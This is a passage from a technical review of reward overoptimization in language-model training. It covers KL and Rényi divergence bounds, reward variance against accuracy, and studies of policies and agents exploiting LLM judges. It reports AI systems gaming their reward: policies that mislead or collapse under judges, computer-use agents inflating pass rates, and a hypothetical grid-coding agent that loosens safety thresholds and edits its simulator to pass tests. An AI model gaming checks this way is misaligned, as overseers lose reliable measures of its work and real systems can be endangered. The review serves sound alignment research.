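KL = 0.01 × ln(0.01/10^−9) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 = 0.15 nats

If the policy instead produces outputs with reward errors above a million, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, it achieves a similar gain with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 would require at least 50 nats.

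This is consistent with the bound of Aouad and colleagues, which limits the gold reward for any policy, however bad its proxy. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can stay within the KL budget and get none of the gain in gold reward that the budget would permit.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of this in two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take 13 nats, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Scores for random tokens were harder to interpret, and a stronger search might find worse cases.

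If errors are light-tailed and also independent of the true reward, their theorem says that weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. The gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments fell instead, and Kwa and colleagues think this is because the errors there depended on quality. One of their examples shows how much the dependence matters. Let true reward be normal with a standard deviation of 1. For answers within one standard deviation of average, add a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and score all other answers exactly. The proxy is then right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But nearly all the highest scores go to ordinary answers with lucky errors, and however strict the selection, the true reward of the selected answers levels off. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because among ordinary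 answers the better ones need less luck.)

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) look for a better limit than KL. They describe the tails of the reward distribution by a number θ, which is 2 for a normal distribution and below 1 for heavy tails. The highest of n scores grows as (ln n)^(1/θ). Raising n from 100 to 10,000 doubles ln n, which multiplies the top score by about 1.4 when θ is 2 and by 4 when θ is 0.5.

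They propose limiting the Rényi divergence instead, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily than KL does. Its order-2 version is the logarithm of the average of P_new/P_start over the new policy's answers. For the policy that produces one-in-a-billion errors 1% of the time, this divergence is 11.5 nats, while the KL is 0.15. For the policy that uses errors above a million, it rises to 18.4, while the KL falls almost to zero. In experiments where they created heavy tails artificially or attacked the reward model directly, this limit kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL limit did.

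The right amount of optimization may also vary by prompt. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the shape of the upper tail for each prompt and choose between ordinary best-of-n and more cautious selection. (They use "heavy tail" differently, for a bounded score where many answers land near the maximum.) This adaptive method beat fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests.

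### When there are too many outcomes to describe

For an agent that acts in the world, the thing to be judged is a whole course of events, and few such courses resemble anything in the training data. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy reward must contain before it is safe for a highly capable agent to maximize it. Their answer is a lower bound:

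bits needed ≥ (1/a) × KL(s ‖ b)

Here s is the average true reward that counts as safe, and b is slightly above the average true reward the agent would get by maximizing a reward function unrelated to the true one. The KL term compares two coin flips, one with probability s of heads and the other with probability b. The attainability a is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent aiming for an outcome could bring it about.

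With s = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the KL term is 2.3 bits. If each outcome has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. The factor 1/a arises because any single safe outcome will probably be out of reach, so the designer has to identify enough safe outcomes to include one the agent can achieve.

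Attainability plays a similar role to p in the bound of Aouad and colleagues. If p is one in a million, 10,000 comparisons can raise the gold reward by at most 0.2 standard deviations. But in their model an uninformative proxy does no harm, because an arbitrary response is as good as one from the starting policy. Marklund and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the starting point is far better than an arbitrary outcome. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot maximizing a random reward function would rearrange the world to increase that reward. In a more concrete example, a coding agent for an electricity grid has to minimize outages and pass simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

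They also prove that a limited amount of optimization can help. Under a mild condition, however few bits a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy within that limit, combined with some strength of KL penalty, improves on the starting point. The theorem doesn't determine how strong the penalty should be.

The weak point of this argument is how it treats generalization. The main theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. A second version groups outcomes with the same reward into cells, so a becomes the attainability of a whole cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that a could stay just as small, but they assume that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A broad cell such as "the grid keeps running" would contain something attainable in almost any environment, and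 the bound would shrink to a few bits. Reward models do generalize to some extent, as the gains on 128 unseen prompts show, but those prompts were of the same kind as the training prompts, and the same policy answered them.

The result also applies only when the designer fixes the reward function before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the function as the agent acts, so that the designer can respond to what the agent does and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open under what conditions this would prevent a catastrophe.

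## Test accuracy and usefulness as a training signal

Developers often choose a reward model by its test accuracy, because training a policy against every candidate would take far more compute. But accuracy is only the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. It doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, and it counts every mistake equally. It also depends on a fixed set of answers, which may be very different from those the policy writes. A reward model with higher test accuracy can therefore produce a worse policy.

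### Why training needs rewards that vary

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyzed policy gradient, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO. These algorithms make an answer more probable if it scores above the policy's current average, and less probable if it scores below. If all the answers that the policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes. The quantity that matters is the reward variance:

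reward variance = average of (reward − average reward)², over the policy's own answers to a prompt

They proved that the training time required for a given gain, in either the proxy or the gold reward, grows at least in proportion to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

where the variance is the starting policy's, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by ten.

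A small example shows how an accurate reward model can lose to an inaccurate one. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers.

| Answer | Gold reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| Gibberish | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly. Model B gets three of the six right, no better than guessing. The policy writes the good, fair and poor answers about a third of the time each and almost never writes gibberish. Model A uses most of its range to separate gibberish from the other three answers, so its reward variance for this policy is only 0.00027, compared with 0.14 for model B.

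In the simplest kind of policy, every answer has its own logit, a number that the softmax function converts into a probability. A small training step changes each logit in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward)

and the gold reward then rises at the rate

sum over answers of probability² × (gold − average gold) × (reward − average reward)

For model A, this is (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.02)/9, or 0.0022. For model B, it is (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)/9, or 0.033. The gold reward therefore initially rises 15 times as fast under model B, which ranks pairs no better than chance.

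With a weaker policy, the result reverses. If the policy writes gibberish half the time and the fair answer the other half, model A's variance is 0.56 and the gold reward rises at a rate of 0.28. Model B scores gibberish above the fair answer, so training with it lowers the gold reward. Razin and colleagues proved general versions of both results for policies of this simple kind. They showed that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost entirely wrong one, and that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy.

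The theory assumes that the algorithm uses the rewards without rescaling them. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. In the example, that would remove model A's disadvantage whenever the group contained no gibberish, but it would also magnify any errors in the small reward differences between those answers. For best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

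### Speed and direction

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an open reward model as the gold reward and trained five proxy reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The proxies differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own answers. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The researchers made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing its rankings. The table shows three of the proxies and both versions of the gold model, with all scores on a common scale.

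| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, no own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model, gaps shrunk | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken gold model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation is partly an artifact of including a reward model built to be accurate but to produce slow gains. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a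 correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. In long runs, the gold reward leveled off sooner when the policy was trained on a proxy than when it was trained on the gold model, and with a proxy it sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence. Reward variance therefore mainly affects how fast the policy changes, while accuracy affects whether those changes raise the gold reward.

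Accuracy and reward variance were both necessary in a second experiment, with four public reward models and several policies. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise with it. The best reward model varied between policies and wasn't always the most accurate one.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) extends the theory to individual mistakes. Model B scores gibberish too highly, but this does little harm to the more capable policy, which almost never writes gibberish, so the error barely affects the update. Some mistakes even help. Suppose a policy writes the best answer 10% of the time, a mediocre one 60% and a bad one 30%, with gold rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. If the policy trains on the exact gold reward, the mediocre answer's logit at first rises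 faster than the best answer's (0.084 compared with 0.054), and training can stall around the mediocre answer. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a 0, its logit falls at first, and the best answer's rises at a rate of 0.09 instead of 0.054.

Versions of accuracy designed using the theory give harmful mistakes more weight. They typically predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

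### What benchmarks predict

A reward model's test accuracy is a good guide to how well it works for best-of-n sampling. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests. The models' average results across these tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO against each of 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but between benchmark scores of 49.8 and 68.5 the policies ended up about equally good. The exception was when the reward model started from a different base model than the policy. Performance then dropped significantly, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. Performance also fell when the prompts used for the reward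 model didn't match those used for the policy. They therefore advise copying the recipe of a top-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy, instead of downloading the finished model.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, also found that accuracy predicted results better for best-of-n than for PPO. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold reward for the others. Accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the share of the possible gold gain that best-of-n achieved, and at 0.64 with the share that PPO achieved. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. For PPO, the most informative test pairs were those whose better answer ranked near the top, plausibly because training moves the policy toward such answers. Raychev and colleagues also cite a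 2025 paper by Kim, Kang and colleagues, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, as evidence that accuracy can predict training outcomes poorly.

There is only weak evidence for the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found this in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* for small T5 policies on one question-answering dataset. But they evaluated the policies with separate reward models that were 70% to 78% accurate, about as accurate as the best ones they were testing, so the apparent advantage could be a measurement error.

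Some of the gap may come from benchmarks that test the wrong thing. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

The reasons behind a judge's verdicts can also matter. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two open judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving when trained against Qwen3-14B but collapsed when trained against RRM-32B. The researchers then used Gemini 3 Pro to check the judges' explanations against reference explanations. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In one case, RRM-32B praised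 a bulleted list when the real difference was empathy. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add lists without becoming more empathetic.

### Judges that reason and judges that answer directly

In their creative-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of test accuracy with training outcomes across model sizes, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies with 0.6 to 8 billion. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering had higher test accuracy on pairs of human-written stories than judges that answered directly.

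Training with the direct judges nevertheless produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. The table gives the Elo difference between the resulting policies, based on the gold judge's verdicts and averaged over each run's five best checkpoints. A positive number means the policy trained with the direct judge was better.

| Policy | Judge | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
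| 0.6B | 4B | −19 | −59 to 25 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +94 | 48 to 134 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +24 | −2 to 65 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +159 | 133 to 214 |
| 4B | 4B | +141 | 93 to 189 |
| 4B | 8B | +25 | −18 to 88 |
| 4B | 14B | +193 | 134 to 257 |
| 8B | 4B | +243 | 189 to 343 |

The average difference is 107 points, enough to win about 65% of comparisons. In five settings, the interval lies entirely above zero. But the intervals account only for the uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons between stories. Each setting had a single training run per type of judge, so nobody knows how much the differences would change in a second run.

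The most accurate version of a single judge also did not produce the best policy. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at seven points in its training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and trained a policy against each version. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final one.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 Elo points between their best checkpoint and their last, compared with 60 for policies trained with direct judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the training judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

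Larger policies reached this turning point sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at about step 130. The largest policy still had the highest peak. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they did not test this.

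A larger policy helped under both kinds of judge. The formula fitted to the 16 runs gives the gain from doubling the policy, shown here in Elo points beside the gain from doubling the judge:

| Change | Judge answers directly | Judge reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the judge's size | 136 | 116 |
| Doubling the policy's size | 176 | 119 |

With direct judges, doubling the policy's size helped more than doubling the judge's. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 1645, while a 4-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge scored 1513. With reasoning judges, doubling the judge's size helped more, and the same two combinations scored 1402 and 1488. The experiment always kept either the policy or the judge at 4 billion parameters, so it can't show whether a larger policy gains more from a larger judge.

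Reward variance does not obviously explain these results, since the judges gave verdicts instead of scores, and DPO learned only from which story won. The number of usable pairs is a closer analogue to reward variance here. Each judge compared every pair of stories in both orders, and training discarded the pair if the verdicts canceled out. Two equally accurate judges can therefore leave the policy with different pairs to learn from, and their mistakes can push it in different directions.

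The main weakness is that the gold judge answers directly, like the judges that did better. Raychev and colleagues checked the result with a different and much larger Qwen3 judge, which compared the best stories from the two kinds of training on 80 prompts. It preferred the direct judges' policies in 42 of the 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. Those policies won 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The gold ratings of the same checkpoints imply win rates of about 68% and 82%, much higher than the observed 43% and 63%, so some of the advantage may be particular to the gold judge.

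The researchers also point out that the two kinds of judges differed in training as well as format. The direct judges were trained to imitate the gold judge's verdicts, while the reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison, made in one domain, is between two complete training methods, so it does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

### A study with the opposite result

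*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a clear advantage for reasoning judges. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, is an open model that reasons before it answers. It scored answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

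Every policy trained against a direct judge eventually collapsed, scoring near-perfectly with its own judge while its score from the gold judge fell. Larger direct judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising to the end of training. Part of that gain came from misleading the gold judge, so it overstates how much the answers improved.

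Test accuracy was again a poor guide to a judge's usefulness as a training signal. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers, corrected for chance, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with gold | Gold reward during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.8 | Rises, then collapses |
| Direct, 14B, with grading criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rises, then collapses |
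| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Fails to reach a high level |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fails to reach a high level |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation first | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation first | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

One version of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less closely than the 14-billion-parameter direct judge did, but training with it produced policies that scored much higher with the gold judge. The other version's agreement with the gold judge was within one point of the first's, but it was not useful for training.

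That last comparison also suggests that the two studies disagree because they trained their reasoning judges differently. Liu and colleagues first taught their successful judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. When they skipped the imitation stage, policies learned to exploit the reasoning judges, much as they had exploited the direct ones. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, with a reward for correct verdicts. Their gold judge writes no reasoning, so there was none to imitate.

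Training a judge only to give correct verdicts can improve its accuracy while making its reasoning worse. When Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge this way, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasoning rose from 40% to 47%. Rewarding the judge only when both the verdict and the reasoning were right lowered that share to 29%. Verdict-only training made little difference to the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter judge.

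The choice of gold judge could also explain some of the conflict. In both studies, the better-performing judges used the same format as the gold judge, which answered directly in one study and reasoned first in the other. A judge that shares the gold judge's format may also share its preferences on unfamiliar answers, and the policy would then earn a higher gold reward whether or not its answers were better. But a shared format isn't enough, since the judges that Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone also reasoned first and still failed.

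Training length may also matter. The creative-writing runs lasted about 460 steps, and the direct judges' policies might have collapsed later, but the two studies used different algorithms and batch sizes, so their step counts aren't directly comparable. Online DPO also keeps the policy close to its starting point, while Liu and colleagues mostly trained without a KL penalty. The missing penalty is probably not the main reason for the collapse, because adding one in their experiments did not prevent it.

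Scoring answers one at a time instead of in pairs probably doesn't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with judges that compared pairs, and reasoning judges again did better. The subject matter may still explain it, since neither study tested the other's tasks with judges trained the same way.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, using about 40, 200 or 1,000 tokens on average. The judges' agreement with the gold judge was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively, and the policies improved in the same order, so the most accurate judge was also the most useful.

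### Agents that use computers

Reward model accuracy also correlates more strongly with training results in some tasks where an agent acts in an environment. *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation in simulated robot tasks, where the reward models predicted rewards from videos and the simulator supplied the true rewards.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate ordinary software through screenshots, clicks and typing. A hand-written rule usually checks whether such an agent has completed its task. SeekJudge replaces the rule with a 9-billion-parameter judge that summarizes each step, then looks more closely at the screenshots it needs. The researchers trained agents on three groups of tasks in OSWorld, a test environment, and measured their success on new tasks with the hand-written rules. The table shows average results for agents based on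 Qwen3-VL-8B. The judge score is F1, which combines the share of a judge's approvals that are correct with the share of actual successes it approves. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in the pass rate on training tasks.

| Reward | Judge score on a fixed test | Success on new tasks | Change according to the reward | Change according to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 74.2 | 31.6% | +13.7 | +9.5 |
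| Rules | n/a | 30.2% | +16.0 | +16.0 |
| OS-Themis | 59.8 | 25.6% | +7.9 | +5.0 |
| CUAJudge | 66.7–68.5 | 25.1% | +30.1 | +5.1 |

The most accurate judge trained the best agents, both here and with a second base model. But a single accuracy score doesn't show how much agents will exploit a judge. CUAJudge was more accurate than OS-Themis on the fixed test, yet its pass rate rose by 30 points, of which 25 were not real improvements according to the rules. Agents hardly exploited OS-Themis, but they did no better on new tasks.

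Across both base models, agents trained with SeekJudge succeeded on 3.3 percentage points more of the new tasks than agents trained with the rules (standard error 1.15), even though the rules also determined what counted as success. The rule-trained agents did better on the training tasks, but there were only 12 to 24 of these per group, so the agents may have learned solutions that transferred less well. The researchers used about 1,000 rule-labeled attempts to tune how SeekJudge combined its scores. Without that tuning, agents trained with SeekJudge still succeeded on 36.5% of one group of tasks, compared with 30.4% for agents trained with the rules.

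SeekJudge also gives graded scores, which should separate an agent's attempts better than pass or fail. On the same group of tasks, replacing pass-or-fail verdicts with a graded score lowered the success rate from 35.9% to 33.6%, and adding scores for individual steps raised it to 38.8%. Repeated runs typically differ by about two points, so these results don't settle whether graded rewards make better training signals.

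## What happens when the policy grows faster than its judge

Developers often train a new policy with a judge they made for an older one. How risky this is depends on what makes a judge exploitable. One view is that only the judge's quality matters, so a judge that makes few mistakes is hard to exploit, however capable the policy. Another is that the capability gap between the policy and the judge matters, so a judge that works well for a small policy can fail for a larger one.

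A simple formula covers both views:

exploitation = c − a × (judge's skill) + b × (policy's skill)

If b is zero, the policy's skill makes no difference. If b equals a, only the difference between the two skills counts.

| Change | Only the judge matters (b = 0) | Only the gap matters (b = a) |
|---|---|---|
| Better judge, same policy | Less exploitation | Less exploitation |
| Better policy, same judge | No change | More exploitation |
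| Both improve equally | Less exploitation | No change |

Both views predict that a better judge helps, so an experiment that changes only the judge can't distinguish between them. Gao and colleagues' sweep over reward-model sizes is therefore compatible with either.

If b is zero, a developer can make one judge that is good enough and keep using it. If b equals a, the judge has to keep improving as long as the policy does. If b is larger than a, exploitation gets worse even when both improve at the same rate.

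### Larger policies and a fixed reward

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments. It varied the agents' capability through network size, training time, action precision and observation noise. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward but less true reward, and with four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly as the agents grew. In a traffic simulation, for example, the true goal was short commutes and the proxy was high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, so the other cars stayed fast but that car never finished its commute.

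The proxy stayed the same in each comparison, so these results contradict the view that only the judge's quality matters. But a hand-written formula is an unusual judge because it has one specific flaw that an agent either finds or doesn't, which may be why the drops were so sudden.

More capable models can also exploit a flawed test less. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests of the same software. Strong and weak models both came close to full marks on the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller. No model closed the gap entirely. A more capable agent is better at finding shortcuts, but it needs them less because it is also better at doing the task properly.

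Gao and colleagues ran a small test of policy size with learned reward models. They optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a reward model with 12 million. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, so the larger policy did not overoptimize noticeably sooner. The gold reward also fell short of the proxy reward by nearly the same amount. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from the optimization. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which was larger than one policy and smaller than the other.

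Their tentative explanation is that RLHF only reweights what the starting policy already does, and a larger starting policy is just a more accurate model of the human demonstrations it learned from. The test compared only two sizes, a factor of five apart, so it could easily have missed a trend. The comparison also depends on how progress is measured, because the larger policy had a lower KL divergence after the same number of training steps and so would have reached its peak later in training. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked after fewer steps in creative-writing experiments, while Rafailov and colleagues found less overoptimization in larger models that served as their own reward models.

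In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters against a fixed reward model with 32 billion. The average gain on mathematics, programming and science questions fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

A larger policy can gain less from training without exploiting the reward model. If training removes a tenth of a policy's errors, a policy with an error rate of 44% gains 4.4 percentage points, while one with an error rate of 19% gains only 1.9. The gain also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters and was at least as large as every policy. This suggests that larger policies had less to learn from this kind of training, regardless of how their size compared with the reward model's. But Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate rewards are part of the problem. In their longer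 runs, the training reward kept rising after results on reasoning benchmarks had leveled off.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

To separate the two views, one can compare a good judge that has a small lead over its policy with a worse judge that has a large lead over a weaker policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, did this with small models and grade-school mathematics. (This is a different Wang from the first author of *WorldPM*.)

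The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. The eight judges had 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama and OLMo-2 families. Each judge was given a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution's final answer was right. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No". Four judges scored both policies and four scored only one, making 12 pairings. Wang trained each pairing two to four times, for 150 to 250 steps, without a KL penalty.

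Wang set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers, and then tracked how many wrong answers passed it:

fooled fraction = (share of wrong answers accepted − share accepted at the start) / (1 − share accepted at the start)

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than before training and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 22% of the larger policy's wrong answers at the start and 54% later, a fooled fraction of 0.41.

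Wang measured judge quality by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The table shows the AUC before training and the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | AUC, 0.5B policy | Fooled fraction, 0.5B policy | AUC, 1.5B policy | Fooled fraction, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
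| Qwen3 0.6B | n/a | n/a | 0.702 | 0.980 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.989 | n/a | n/a |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.975 | 0.677 | 0.965 |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 0.834 | 0.697 | 0.802 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.816 | 0.808 | 0.654 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.853 | n/a | n/a |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.374 | 0.873 | 0.414 |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 0.673 | n/a | n/a |

Judges that discriminated better tended to be harder to exploit. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The larger judge did better within each family that had judges of more than one size, but size was a poor guide across families. With the same policy, the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

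In this training, no pairing of policy and judge raised held-out accuracy by more than 4 percentage points on average, and accuracy collapsed with the weakest judges. The smaller policy fell from 33% to 2% with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy improved by about 5 points, so its poor results were due to the judges. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even then. The experiment therefore measures how policies exploit errors that a judge had from the start, not the rise and fall of gold reward that Gao and colleagues studied.

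Most of the accepted wrong answers that Wang examined were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored this solution 0.82.

### Evidence against the gap, and its limits

Wang defined the capability gap as logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). A larger gap means the judge is further ahead of the policy. Before running the decisive experiments, Wang picked two comparisons in which the policy-judge pair with the larger gap has the worse judge.

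| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's lead | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.5 | Later fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| First | 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner and accepted a larger share of wrong answers, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap decided the outcome. The gap formula subtracts skill at solving problems from skill at judging them. These skills aren't on a common scale, but ranking the pairings by the ratio of judge size to policy size gives the same order.

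Four judges scored both policies, which allows a more direct comparison. Tripling the policy's size barely changed the fooled fraction for three of them, and for the fourth, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the fraction was lower with the larger policy. It is less clear whether the larger policy fools judges sooner. It took 90 steps to bring the 7-billion-parameter judge to a fooled fraction of 0.5, compared with 192 for the smaller policy, but both took 45 to 50 steps to reach 0.3. Wang puts little weight on the difference at 0.5 because that threshold is just above the level where this judge's curves flatten out.

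These results suggest that b is close to zero, but they leave out one effect of policy size. Before any reinforcement learning, all four judges had a lower AUC with the larger policy. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge initially accepted 45% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 56% of the larger one's. A better policy makes mistakes that are harder to spot, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that better answers are harder to judge. The fooled fraction leaves out this loss because it measures only the change since the start. Since AUC counts the loss as lower judge quality, part of the judge's apparent effect is really an effect of the gap.

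Twelve pairings are also too few to separate the two explanations. For a given policy, the gap is the logit of the AUC minus a constant, so both measures rank the judges in the same order. Only the difference between the two policies can distinguish the measures. The fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the gap, but the interval for the difference between these correlations includes zero. That interval is also too narrow, because it treats the pairings as independent although they share judges and policies.

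Only one pairing had a judge smaller than its policy. That judge, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 58.5% of the problems, compared with 61% for the policy. It failed no earlier than the Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters, at least at the lower threshold, and both ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so their final results could hardly differ. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about policies that are clearly more capable than their judge. With only two policy sizes, it would also miss a sudden transition like the one Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found.

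Wang also tried to predict how well a judge would hold up from measurements made before training. On the first eight pairings, the best of eight candidate measures was a calibration slope, which relates an answer's correctness to the judge's raw score. On three new judges, the slope did no better than AUC. AUC ranked all three correctly, but a random ordering would do so one time in six.

### When the policy overtakes the judge

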